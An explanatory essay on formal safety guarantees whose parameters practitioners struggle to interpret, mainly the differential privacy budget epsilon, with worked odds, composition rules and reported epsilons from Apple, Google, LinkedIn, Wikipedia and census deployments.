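# Formal safety guarantees whose parameters practitioners cannot interpret

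## What is a formal safety guarantee, and what does its parameter do?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical theorem that a piece of software, a statistical procedure or a machine learning system has a stated property, for example that it never crashes or that it reveals little about any one person. Testing covers only the finite number of cases that testers try, while a theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including those nobody thought to try. This matters most when an attacker is looking for cases the testers missed.

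Nearly all such theorems contain a number that sets how strong the guarantee is. Someone has to choose that number, and usually someone else has to accept it. Practitioners here include the engineer who configures a database, the manager who approves its release, and the official or customer who relies on it. Few of them work on the underlying theory. The proof does not establish whether they understand the number, or whether the guarantee helps them if they don't.

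### The general form

These guarantees all have the form "under assumptions A, system S has property P up to parameter k." Four examples illustrate the range.

- A privacy budget: provided that the software draws its random noise as designed, no published result becomes more or less likely by a factor above e to the power epsilon when one person's data enter or leave the dataset.
- A robustness radius: provided that the deployed image classifier computes the function its developers analysed, its answer for a given photograph stays the same under every alteration smaller than a distance r.
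- A bounded software proof: provided that a mathematical model of the processor and operating system is accurate, a compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- A bound on the probability of harm: provided that a mathematical model of the surrounding world is accurate, an AI system violates its safety specification with a probability of at most p.

The property in the privacy example is differential privacy, whose parameter is epsilon. For the software example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the 64-megabyte limit and the modelled environment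 of RISC-V processors and Linux. An entry point is a small program that testers use to feed random inputs to a library, so the theorems cover those 239 programs, not every possible use of the libraries.

For general-purpose AI, the harm bound is still a proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that carries a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

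A theorem of this form holds for any system at some value of k. Every classifier gives a constant answer within a radius of zero, and every AI system causes harm with a probability of at most one. Saying that a system "has a formal guarantee" without stating k therefore tells readers almost nothing. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) illustrates this for privacy with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten, which count as "indistinguishable" in the technical sense once the parameter epsilon reaches 1.61.

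A larger radius or input limit makes a guarantee stronger, while a larger epsilon or harm probability makes it weaker. An input limit in megabytes has a familiar unit, but a radius depends on the rule chosen for measuring the distance between two images, and epsilon, the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, has no everyday unit.

Even a plain probability can mislead, as in a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues where the number measures doubt about the assumptions. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (here ε is an error rate, unrelated to the privacy budget), and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps. The real system then meets it with probability at least (1 − ε) to the power n. Over a thousand steps, that is about 37% for an error rate of one in a thousand and about 90% for one in ten thousand. Someone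 who saw only the 0.1% error rate would probably think the system far safer than the proof can show.

### When is a parameter interpretable?

A working test asks four things of the person who uses the number.

1. Can they name the outcome that it limits?
2. Can they compare two values, including values from different systems?
3. Can they tell when a value is too weak for their purpose?
4. Can they check that a reported value is the true one?

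The 64-megabyte limit is fairly easy to interpret. The outcome at issue is a crash or a memory error. A limit of 64 covers more inputs than a limit of 32, though how much that matters depends on what each program normally receives. An engineer whose service accepts 100-megabyte files can see at once that the theorem does not cover them. Machine-written proofs have an advantage in checking. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it hardly matters if a language model produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects anything invalid. A user who has the proof can rerun the checker without following the argument.

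Nobody can determine epsilon from a published table of statistics alone. An outsider needs the code that produced the table, or has to trust the publisher's account of that code.

Whether a number passes the test depends on who is using it. Specialists and lawyers are both practitioners, but an epsilon that a specialist can compare and criticise may be opaque to the lawyer who must decide whether it satisfies a statute. People who understand the value may still disagree about what it should be, as they can with a speed limit.

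### Three ways a guarantee might change behaviour

The claim that a guarantee "changes behaviour" could be about the system, the people who set the parameter, or the people who rely on the result.

The theorem is about the system's behaviour. A differentially private program adds noise that an ordinary version would not. A software proof need not change the program, although the work of proving may lead to changes. Anthropic reports that its project found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The theorem holds whether or not people understand it or can follow its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts the history of one such theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months of painstaking work to verify, and a computer has now checked a formal version.

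But somebody still had to confirm that the formal statement in the computer matched the one mathematicians mean, because a checker only verifies that the proof establishes the statement it was given. So even when a machine handles the proof, people have to check the statement themselves, and the parameter is part of the statement.

An engineer who sets the parameter epsilon might use the theory to work out which attacks a given value rules out and choose accordingly, or might copy a default. The choice matters because a program with a very large epsilon still satisfies its theorem even though it adds hardly any noise.

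The people who rely on a guarantee act on it in other ways. For example, a patient agrees to share records, a company connects a verified component to the internet, or a regulator drops an inspection. If they cannot tell a strong parameter value from a weak one, they will presumably respond to the fact that a guarantee exists, however weak it is. Misunderstanding the parameter cannot make the theorem false, so it can cause harm only through the choices of the people who set the parameter and those who rely on the guarantee.

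### Judson and Feigenbaum's account

Judson and Feigenbaum offer the fullest general account of why such parameters go unexamined. They argue from cases in cryptography, privacy and machine learning. They did not interview practitioners or test what they understand, so the hazards they describe are well-motivated but untested hypotheses about people. They group three kinds of technical detail that a system's social effects can depend on.

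A heuristic model is a simplified setting that researchers use when they cannot complete a proof in the standard one. For example, cryptographers replace a real component with an idealised source of randomness, called a "random oracle", and prove security for that version. The method is widely used, although in certain contrived cases it yields security proofs for insecure designs.

The relevant assumptions are specific statements that researchers believe but have not proved, and can examine apart from any application. One example is that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem. Another is that an aircraft's sensor reports the true state of the flight. This assumption failed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, when the control software acted on inaccurate sensor readings.

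Finally, parameters select one algorithm from a family that shares a design. A researcher who does not know the right balance between, say, privacy and accuracy can leave it adjustable and let whoever deploys the algorithm decide. In the general form above, heuristic models and assumptions are part of A, and the parameter is k.

The paper lists six hazards that these details pose to proper scrutiny. The first is obscurity: the details are purely technical, so an outsider may not know they exist. Judson and Feigenbaum reviewed three influential legal articles on privacy, discrimination and accountability in computing, all of which they admire, and found little in them about the parameters and assumptions behind the techniques they discuss. One article reproduced a figure in which the trade-off between privacy and usefulness depends on a parameter, but left the details outside its scope.

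They also describe what they call the pretence of formalism. People readily accept that a programmer designs an algorithm, but the value of a Greek letter in a theorem looks more like a mathematical result, even when its basis is only social or empirical. Their example is a court filing in which the US Census Bureau defended differential privacy as "mathematically grounded". They observe that this was true, but that the Bureau's epsilon of 19.61 was not derived mathematically.

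The hazard of inaccessibility arises when someone knows about a detail but cannot grasp its consequences. By contrast, Celis and colleagues designed a fair-ranking algorithm whose parameters are easy to interpret. The algorithm, which might order the results of an image search, looks for the most useful ordering in which at least L and at most U of the top k results have a given property. For instance, one could require that between three and seven of the first ten pictures of chief executives show women. Anyone can understand that rule, argue about it and count the pictures. Companies, legislatures and courts already settle questions of this kind.

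They contrast quotas with two parameters called epsilon, the privacy budget and a parameter in robust machine learning. The second is the size of the input changes that developers train a classifier to withstand, so it is a training setting and not a proved radius. Raising it makes the classifier ignore small changes, including those that distinguish one kind of object from another. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy on real datasets fell as this epsilon rose. A quota acts on one visible feature of the ranking, whereas epsilon shifts the whole balance between robustness and accuracy. A slight adjustment can cause new errors with serious consequences for some people while barely changing average accuracy. It is hard to imagine a legislature debating epsilon as it might debate a quota.

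The quotas are readable, but no calculation yields the right ones. This is part of the fourth hazard, indeterminism and unfalsifiability. A detail is indeterminate if no technical notion captures all the failures that could follow from it, and unfalsifiable if nobody can show on technical grounds alone that a choice was wrong. Judson and Feigenbaum apply both labels to the quotas and the two epsilons. One can show that some epsilon fails to stop a particular attack on particular data, but whether it was the wrong choice depends on what counts as a violation of privacy and how valuable the statistics were.

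The paper's remaining two hazards concern institutions. Researchers earn more credit for new theory than for working out how to set a parameter. For example, a 2020 survey that counted about 225 variants of differential privacy gave one short paragraph to choosing epsilon. The details may also be a weak point in regulation, because a rule that requires a technique can have no effect if regulators ignore the technique's parameter values. According to the paper, none of these harms is inevitable, and deployments of differential privacy, including its use in the census, have almost certainly brought real gains in privacy.

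### Which hazards belong to parameters?

None of the six applies only to parameters, but some affect parameters more than they affect unproved assumptions. Obscurity and the shortage of research attention affect both about equally. The pretence of formalism affects parameters more, because choosing an epsilon is in large part a social decision expressed in mathematical notation, while a hardness assumption really is a mathematical statement, so its formal appearance misleads nobody about its nature. Inaccessibility also affects parameters more, if only because outsiders must often approve a number and seldom have to approve a random oracle.

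The three kinds differ most clearly in their indeterminism. According to the paper, researchers can usually refute a false assumption by proof or experiment, and can usually say what would follow if a heuristic model failed. With many parameters, they can do neither. Exceptions include the length of a cryptographic key, where experts can estimate the resources an attack would require, and the amount of training data a learning algorithm needs for a chosen accuracy. In these cases, theory links the number to a measurable outcome.

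An opponent can defeat a formal guarantee by finding a false assumption or making one false. But someone who can set the parameter only has to choose a weak value, and the theorem remains true. The US government did this in the 1990s when it restricted exported cryptography to short keys. Similarly, a law that required differential privacy but set no ceiling on epsilon would let a company comply while protecting almost nobody.

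## What does a privacy budget of 1, 8 or 20 promise?

Legislators would have to know what a given value of epsilon rules out before they could cap it. For any epsilon, one can calculate exactly how far an observer's belief about a person may move because of that person's data. But what the guarantee rules out also depends on where noise is added and what counts as one person's data, which epsilon does not specify.

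### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised computation, meaning one whose output varies from run to run because it includes random noise. A computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A(D) is the output of the computation on dataset D, and P is a probability over the noise only, since the datasets are fixed. S can be any result, such as "the published count is above 600". Epsilon (ε) sets the maximum factor, e^ε, by which one person's data can change the probability of that result. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases.

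Epsilon limits the extra risk that comes from being in the data, and is not the probability of any harm. The baseline is the same analysis run without that person's data, rather than no analysis at all. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee stand whose statistics reveal that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess the tastes of a particular Joe, whether or not he ever bought one.

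Delta (δ) is a small allowance by which the epsilon bound may fail. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ is zero. A positive δ can allow a serious privacy breach. For example, a program that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes their whole record, with no noise, satisfies the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. Near and Darais therefore want δ to be very small compared with 1/n, and they prefer variants of the definition that exclude such failures. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) have since issued the final version of the guidelines.

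Delta also affects the epsilon that a publisher reports. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a popular variant, has a parameter called ρ (rho), which publishers usually convert to an epsilon and a delta. Near and Darais show that a ρ of 0.1 converts to an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 0.01 and to 4.39 with a delta of 10⁻²⁰, although the noise is identical in both cases.

### What an observer may come to believe

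Suppose an observer knows every other record in a dataset but is unsure whether a target's record is in it. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new odds that it is are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the published output's probability with the target to its probability without. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. If the observer initially puts the probability at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. At an epsilon of 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23%.

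| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 69% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.999998% | 99.9999998% |

Belief can fall by the same factor. At an epsilon of 1, a suspicion of 50% can drop to 27%.

The privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines plots these limits as curves in his blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* and remarks that for larger values of epsilon they get "scary quite fast". His later post, *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, gives the example of an epsilon of 7, which can raise a 10% suspicion above 99%. Because epsilon is an exponent, the permitted factor is about 1,100 times as large at 8 as at 1, rather than eight times. Between 8 and 20 it grows another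 160,000 times, but the limit on the observer's suspicion hardly rises because it was already close to certainty.

These are ceilings. They apply to the most revealing output that a computation could produce, and many computations seldom or never produce it.

### The odds for one answer in a count

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, devised a simple example to explain epsilon to survey respondents. It shows how often an observer would be right. A company asks the members of a team whether they feel supported by their manager, adds noise to the number of "no" answers and reports the result. One employee wants to answer no. The manager knows that everyone else answered yes, so the true count is 1 if the employee takes part and 0 otherwise.

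The company adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a typical size of 1/ε. The report can therefore be fractional or even negative. Reports near 1 are likelier if the true count is 1, and reports near 0 are likelier if it is 0. The two probability curves cross at one half, so the manager's best rule is to guess "no" whenever the report exceeds one half. If the employee did answer no, this rule fails only when the noise is below −½, which happens with probability ½e^(−ε/2). By symmetry, the rule fails equally often when the employee stayed out. The manager is therefore right with probability

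1 − ½e^(−ε/2).

This happens 52 times in 100 at an epsilon of 0.1, 61 at 0.5, 82 at 2 and 93 at 4. The same formula gives 70 at 1 and 99 at 8.

At an epsilon of 2, a manager who starts out 50% sure of the employee's answer can become at most 88% sure. This ceiling is somewhat above the manager's 82% success rate because reports close to one half barely change that belief. But if the employee answered no, the report has a 50% chance of exceeding 1, and any report above 1 raises the manager's belief to the full 88%.

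Statisticians can read the same limit as a pair of error rates. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell from an output whether a given person's data were used. A false positive means declaring an absent person present, and a false negative means missing a person who is present. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025), the guarantee is that multiplying either error rate by e^ε and adding the other gives at least 1 − δ. If δ is zero and the attacker accepts false positives 1% of the time, then at an epsilon of 1 they can detect at most 2.7% of the people who are present. That limit rises to 20% at an epsilon of 3 and 99.3% at 5. Someone who works with medical tests could probably use these figures, but only after a specialist has done the conversion.

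### Coin flips, browsing histories and emoji

Survey researchers were adding noise to answers decades before anyone defined differential privacy. In randomised response, which dates from 1965, a participant asked a sensitive question, such as whether they use illegal drugs, secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75%, and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

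The researcher can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 participants say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second coin, which leaves 150 yeses among the 500 or so truthful answers, or 30%. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) describes a version with less noise, in which participants roll a die and answer at random only if they roll a 1. Eleven in twelve answers are then true, and epsilon rises to ln 11, about 2.4.

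For one yes/no answer, *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) sets the probability that a participant reports the truth at e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Equivalently, if the software flips an answer with probability p, ε is ln((1 − p)/p).

The relation becomes much harder to interpret when one person gives many answers. Smart and colleagues designed a study around software that would report whether a participant had visited each of 200 websites, flipping each answer with probability p. Epsilon for the whole history is 200·ln((1 − p)/p).

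- If 1% of answers are flipped, the total is 919.
- If 25% are flipped, it is 220. This is the coin-flip survey, repeated 200 times.
- If 49% are flipped, it is 8.0.

(Smart and colleagues' own figures, apparently rounded up, are 920, 220 and 9.) At an epsilon of 8, this design gives nearly random answers. A report about any one website moves an observer's belief from 50% to 51%. If the observer has to choose between two complete histories that disagree about all 200 sites, picking the one that matches more of the reported answers succeeds only about 61% of the time. The belief ceiling of 99.97% is still formally correct, but the observer would reach it only if none of the 200 answers were flipped, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10^58.

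Adding this much noise means a survey needs far more participants. By the variance formula for randomised response, a collector who flips 49% of answers needs about 830,000 participants to estimate a website's popularity as well as one who flips 25% can with 1,000.

Cyffers uses an emoji example to argue that intuitions from yes/no questions tend to overstate the risk in more complex settings. Suppose a phone reports a user's favourite emoji out of 3,790, sending the true one with some probability and otherwise picking at random among the rest. At the coin-flip survey's epsilon of ln 3, the phone would send a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To send the right one 75% of the time, as in that survey, it needs an epsilon of ln(3 × 3,789), or about 9.3.

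The two surveys produce true reports equally often, but they are not equally private. The coin-flip report raises an observer's chance of guessing a yes/no answer from 50% to 75%, while the emoji report raises the chance of guessing someone's favourite from 1 in 3,790 to 75%. If the observer had already narrowed the choice to two emoji and the phone sent one of them, the observer could be 99.99% sure that it was the favourite. Whether a privacy budget of 9.3 is acceptable depends on what the observer already knew and how much people mind others knowing their favourite emoji.

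### One event, one visit or one person?

The definition compares datasets that "differ in one person's data", and an engineer must decide what that phrase means in code. This choice is called the unit of privacy. Neighbouring datasets differ in one event, such as a single purchase, under event-level privacy, and in everything about one user under user-level privacy. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon.

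They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. An observer wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. An event-level guarantee hides the difference between 610 lattes and 611, but the observer doesn't need to know that difference. The guarantee also implies a limit for larger differences, because one can apply the inequality once for each extra purchase, but the epsilons add up. Going from 30 purchases to 200 takes 170 steps, so an event-level epsilon of 0.1 permits a factor of e^17, about 24 million.

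*Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) raises the same problem for film recommendations. Protecting each film separately does not hide that a viewer watches a lot of pornography, but protecting the whole viewing history does. The two kinds of protection differ little when each person contributes little data, as on a website for assessing flu symptoms, which most visitors use only a few times.

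*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) prints the Mona Lisa as a grid made up of two characters, then flips each character with probability 25%. The painting is still recognisable, although nobody can be sure what any single position originally held. This is a success if each pixel is a separate person, because the statistics survive and the individuals are hidden, but a failure if all the pixels belong to one person.

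One system can therefore have several correct epsilons. In Ted's invented example, a hospital group trains a model on patients' visits. Epsilon is 21 for everything about a person, 7 for one visit and 2 for one diagnosis. Three quarters of the patients came only once, so their personal epsilon is also 7. The group could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 2022 paper *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* treats such detail as a strength. In its analysis of the 2020 US census, it rejects the common belief that a single number must summarise the guarantee, and instead tailors its statements to the inference an attacker might attempt.

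### Adding up the losses

Each further use of the same data reveals a little more, and differential privacy's rule for the total is called composition. Suppose two computations each satisfy pure differential privacy with parameter ε, and their noise is independent. The probability of any pair of outputs is then the product of their separate probabilities. One person's data can change each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε). Together, the two computations therefore satisfy pure differential privacy with parameter 2ε, the sum of their separate parameters.

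This is why practitioners speak of a privacy budget. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a budget of 2, which an organisation could divide between two computations at 1 each, or between one at 1 and two at ½, with noisier results from the two at ½. Once the budget is used up, the organisation must permanently stop querying the dataset. Failed analyses count too, even if nobody publishes them, because their results influence what the analyst publishes next.

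If the budget resets every day, an epsilon of 1 permits a total of 365 over a year. Near and Darais point out that a daily limit protects what someone does on one day but not what they do every day, such as driving home.

Adding epsilons gives a safe upper limit on the total, but that limit may be far too pessimistic. Specialists can often prove a lower total for the same program. In Ted's hospital example, better accounting cuts epsilon from 42 to 21. In the browsing history example, with 49% of answers flipped, addition gives 8.0, but a normal approximation gives roughly 2.3 if one accepts a δ of one in 100,000. A published epsilon may therefore fall because the mathematics improved, while the data subjects remain as exposed as before.

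### Who adds the noise?

In the central model, an organisation collects the true data and adds noise when it publishes results, as in the employee survey. Epsilon applies only to the published results, so it doesn't limit what a thief could learn by copying the raw database. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending any data, as in the coin-flip survey. This protects people from the collector as well as from the public.

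Central and local epsilons describe protection from different parties, and the same value also gives very different accuracy. In a yes/no survey of 1,000 people with an epsilon of ln 3, central Laplace noise gives the count a standard error of about 1.3 people. Local coin flips give a standard error of about 27 people, because every participant contributes some noise.

### Are small epsilons alike and large ones different?

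Dwork and colleagues argue that all small epsilons are alike, but "each large ε is large after its own fashion".

The argument about small values of epsilon rests on a thought experiment. Humans and ghosts share a world and behave identically, except that ghosts have no records in any statistical database. An adversary has fifty years to find out whether a certain fifty-year-old is a human or a ghost. She may know everything else about the target, run clinical trials, fill databases with people of her choosing and expose the target to chemicals. If the total epsilon across all databases is small, she still cannot tell. Since the databases do not reveal whether the target has records, they cannot reveal what those records contain. This reasoning does not depend on the type of data or the algorithm, so it applies to every system with a small epsilon.

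With a large epsilon, the adversary may succeed, and we then can't infer what else she learns. Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a database floss regularly. One program prints everybody's name and flossing habits, and another prints only the total. Neither adds noise, so both have an infinite epsilon, but few people would consider them equally invasive. Adding a tiny amount of noise to each program makes both epsilons finite but very large, and the programs still differ enormously in how invasive they are.

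We can test the claim on the designs described above. Each figure in this table is the chance that an observer who starts out thinking two possibilities equally likely guesses the right one.

| What the person contributes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer, flipped at random | 52.5% | 73% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| One yes/no answer in a noisy count | 52.4% | 70% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
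| One emoji out of 3,790 (two candidates) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72% | over 99.99% |
| 200 yes/no answers, each flipped (two opposite histories) | 50.1% | 51% | 61% | 76% |

The calculations support Dwork and colleagues. At an epsilon of 0.1, the four designs lie within 2.5 percentage points of one another, but at 8 they range from weak evidence to near certainty. The designs can differ more at 8 because epsilon sets only a ceiling, which rises from 52.5% at 0.1 to 99.97% at 8.

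They also show that "small" has to mean well below 1. At an epsilon of 1, the observer's success varies between 50% and 73%. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but this is a judgement about acceptable risk and a looser standard than the ghost argument needs. Cyffers extends the idea to 1.1, the epsilon of the coin-flip survey, noting that the survey was private enough for people to trust it. But people may have trusted it more because anyone can carry out the procedure with a coin than because its epsilon was 1.1.

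A small epsilon is also reassuring only if it covers all of a person's data. An epsilon of 0.1 for each latte is a very weak guarantee for a customer who bought 610 of them.

Someone approving a system can accept a total user-level budget of 0.1, with a negligible delta, without knowing anything about the algorithm, provided that the software is correct. A total of 8 or 20 gives no useful proof that the system doesn't leak, though it doesn't prove that it does. To judge such a system, the approver would need to know the unit of privacy, how the noise is added, how the total was calculated and probably the results of some attempted attacks.

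## Which epsilon values are reported, and do they still protect anyone?

Organisations that publish an epsilon often leave out the unit of privacy or the period it covers. Damien Desfontaines keeps the best-known public record, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, and includes a project in the main list only if its documents give both the epsilon and the unit. Many projects do not meet this requirement. For one text-selection feature on Android, Google has described the epsilon only as "in the hundreds".

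The table shows a selection of reported epsilon values. The Apple rows come from *Differential Privacy*, the company's own overview for iOS 11. The VaultGemma row comes from Google's 2025 report on that language model, which the company trained from scratch with differential privacy. The other rows follow Ted's list.

| Deployment | Epsilon | Delta | Unit of privacy | Period | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
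| Apple, emoji | 4 | 0 | one donation of data | one donation a day | local |
| Apple, search suggestions (Lookup Hints) | 4 | 0 | one donation of data | two donations a day | local |
| Microsoft, Windows app usage | 1.67 | 0 | one user | six hours | local |
| Google, Community Mobility Reports | 2.64 | 0 | one user | one day | central |
| Google, VaultGemma | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 consecutive tokens of text | one training run | central |
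| LinkedIn, audience statistics, one query | 0.15 | 10⁻¹⁰ | one user | one query | central |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics, full allowance | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | one user, per analyst | one month | central |
| OnTheMap, US homes and workplaces | 8.6 | 10⁻⁵ | one person | one release | central |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, trafficking data | 12 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | one victim | one release | central |
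| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | 0 | one single-baby birth | one release | central |
| Wikipedia page views, 2015–2017 | 1 | 0 | 300 page views | one day | central |
| Wikipedia page views, 2017–2023 | 1 | 0 | 30 page views | one day | central |
| Wikipedia page views, since February 2023 | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵ | one user | one day | central |

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reviewed 42 such deployments and compared them with 81 academic papers. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 in the academic papers. For simple counts, researchers typically used 0.05 to 0.2, while Apple used values as high as 8. Values were significantly higher under local noise than under central noise, as expected, since local noise reduces accuracy far more at the same epsilon. The medians are only a rough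 guide because they mix budgets that renew every day with budgets for a single release.

Organizations are adding newer deployments to a public registry that opened as a prototype in September 2025. Apple, Microsoft and the National Statistics Office of Korea have reported deployments there, according to Harvard's engineering school. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a related prototype with 21 deployments, in which the simplest kind of entry need not state an epsilon. Apple explains the protection for Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, by saying that hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can discover it.

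### Why the rows cannot be compared

The two older Wikipedia datasets both have an epsilon of 1. If a reader opened 300 pages in one day, all of that reading together can change the probability of any output in the 2015–2017 data by a factor of at most 2.7. In the 2017–2023 data, the guarantee covers blocks of 30 views, so the epsilons for the reader's ten blocks add up to 10 and the limit rises to a factor of about 22,000.

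LinkedIn's two rows describe a single system, which marketers query to learn who reads their posts. One answer has an epsilon of 0.15. An analyst who uses the whole monthly allowance reaches 34.9, and the allowance renews each month. Each analyst has a separate allowance, so two who pool their results reach a total of 69.8. LinkedIn takes other precautions, such as giving the same noisy answer when someone repeats a query on the same day, so that analysts can't average the noise away.

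Sometimes neither of two guarantees is stronger overall. Ted compares an epsilon of 0.2 for each day of a user's data with an epsilon of 3 for each month. The daily guarantee is better at hiding what someone did on one particular day. Over a 30-day month, its epsilon adds up to 6, so the monthly guarantee is better at hiding a habit.

Two sources can report different epsilons for the same noise. The US Census Bureau has published trial tables of business statistics with a ρ (the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy) of 12.058. Khavkin and Toch report an epsilon of 35.62, which matches the standard conversion formula, ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Ted uses a tighter conversion and gets 34.92.

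Even within one product, the guarantee may depend on the user's language. Google trains a separate word-prediction model for each language of its phone keyboard, Gboard, and the epsilons for these models on Ted's list range from 0.69 to 10.61. Khavkin and Toch record the US English model's protection both as covering all the data from a device and as covering a device's data for 24 hours. These would be very different guarantees for someone who types every day.

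### Apple's epsilon: 1, 4, 16 or more?

Sources disagree about Apple's epsilon mostly because they count different things in different years. When Apple announced its use of differential privacy in 2016, it published no epsilon. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) set out to recover it from the software. They decompiled the code, traced it as it ran, and typed emoji and misspelt words to see which records the computer prepared for sending.

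Each record had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but Apple's software allowed several records a day: two new words at 2 each, ten links into apps at 1 each, one emoji at 1 and one search at 1, for a daily total of 16. The link feature did not yet work on the Mac, so the daily total there could reach only 6. On the iPhone version examined, the maximum was 14.

Unused allowance carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then two in each of ten languages could use up a budget of 10 that day and another 10 the next. Apple also changed the settings without public notice. It doubled the daily number of new words between two minor versions of macOS, and raised the permitted daily total by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11.

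Cyffers later wrote that Apple had advertised a privacy budget of 1. But Tang and colleagues found the values of 1 and 2 as settings in the code, and reported that Apple had ignored requests for the figure.

Apple then published the overview that the table draws on. It gives an epsilon for each donation and a daily limit on donations. Together, these imply a total epsilon of 38 a day for a person who uses every listed feature, if each feature has its own allowance. Ted's list gives a daily epsilon of 16 each for new words and the Safari browser's autoplay settings, while the overview implies 8 for each. Apple may have revised its documents in between.

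The overview also describes protections that epsilon does not measure. Donations carry no identifier, Apple does not store the sender's IP address, and it deletes the data after at most 18 months. If nobody can tell which donations came from the same phone, nobody can combine them, and the running total greatly overstates the danger. The digital rights group Access Now replied that the loss measured by epsilon still grows without limit over time, and would reach 2,920 after a year for search suggestions alone. Both points are correct, but Apple's requires users to trust its handling of the data, and local noise was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

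### How epsilon can fall without more privacy

Developers have good reason to look for ways to lower epsilon without adding noise. Cyffers reports that the best image classifiers reach about 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, while a fully private one with an epsilon of 8 reaches 39.2%. Private language models with an epsilon of 2 perform about as well as ordinary ones did five years earlier.

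One way to report a lower epsilon is to protect a smaller unit of data. Google once shared location data with researchers at an epsilon of 0.66. The resulting paper did not state the unit, so readers could have assumed the guarantee covered everything about a person. After other researchers objected, its authors clarified that the guarantee covered one user's trips from one area of about 1.3 square kilometres to another during one week. For someone who makes the same commute all year, the weekly epsilons add up to about 34.

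VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. According to Google, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one such sequence, but it may well learn one that occurs in many. An epsilon of 2 therefore gives good protection to a person mentioned once on a single web page, but the guarantee is much weaker for someone whose address appears on fifty pages.

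A second way is to assume a trusted server. In federated learning, phones train a shared model and send their updates to a server, which adds them together. If each phone adds independent Gaussian noise to its update, the noise in the sum of n updates is √n times as large as the noise in one, but one person's influence on the sum is no larger. Epsilon is therefore about √n times smaller when measured on the sum than on each phone's message, even though the phones do nothing differently. With 10,000 phones, an epsilon of 10 becomes about 0.1.

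Google reports a local epsilon of 10 and a central epsilon of 0.32 for a system that discovers new words for Gboard. The central figure is correct for outsiders who see only the sum, but it doesn't describe what the server could learn from the separate messages. Cyffers argues that reviewers should not reject a system with a larger epsilon in favour of one with a smaller epsilon when the two are equally secure in practice.

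Developers can also exclude part of each record from protection. Label differential privacy protects only the answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease, and treats the patient's other details as public. Cyffers objects that if the model can predict the disease from those other details, they are sensitive too.

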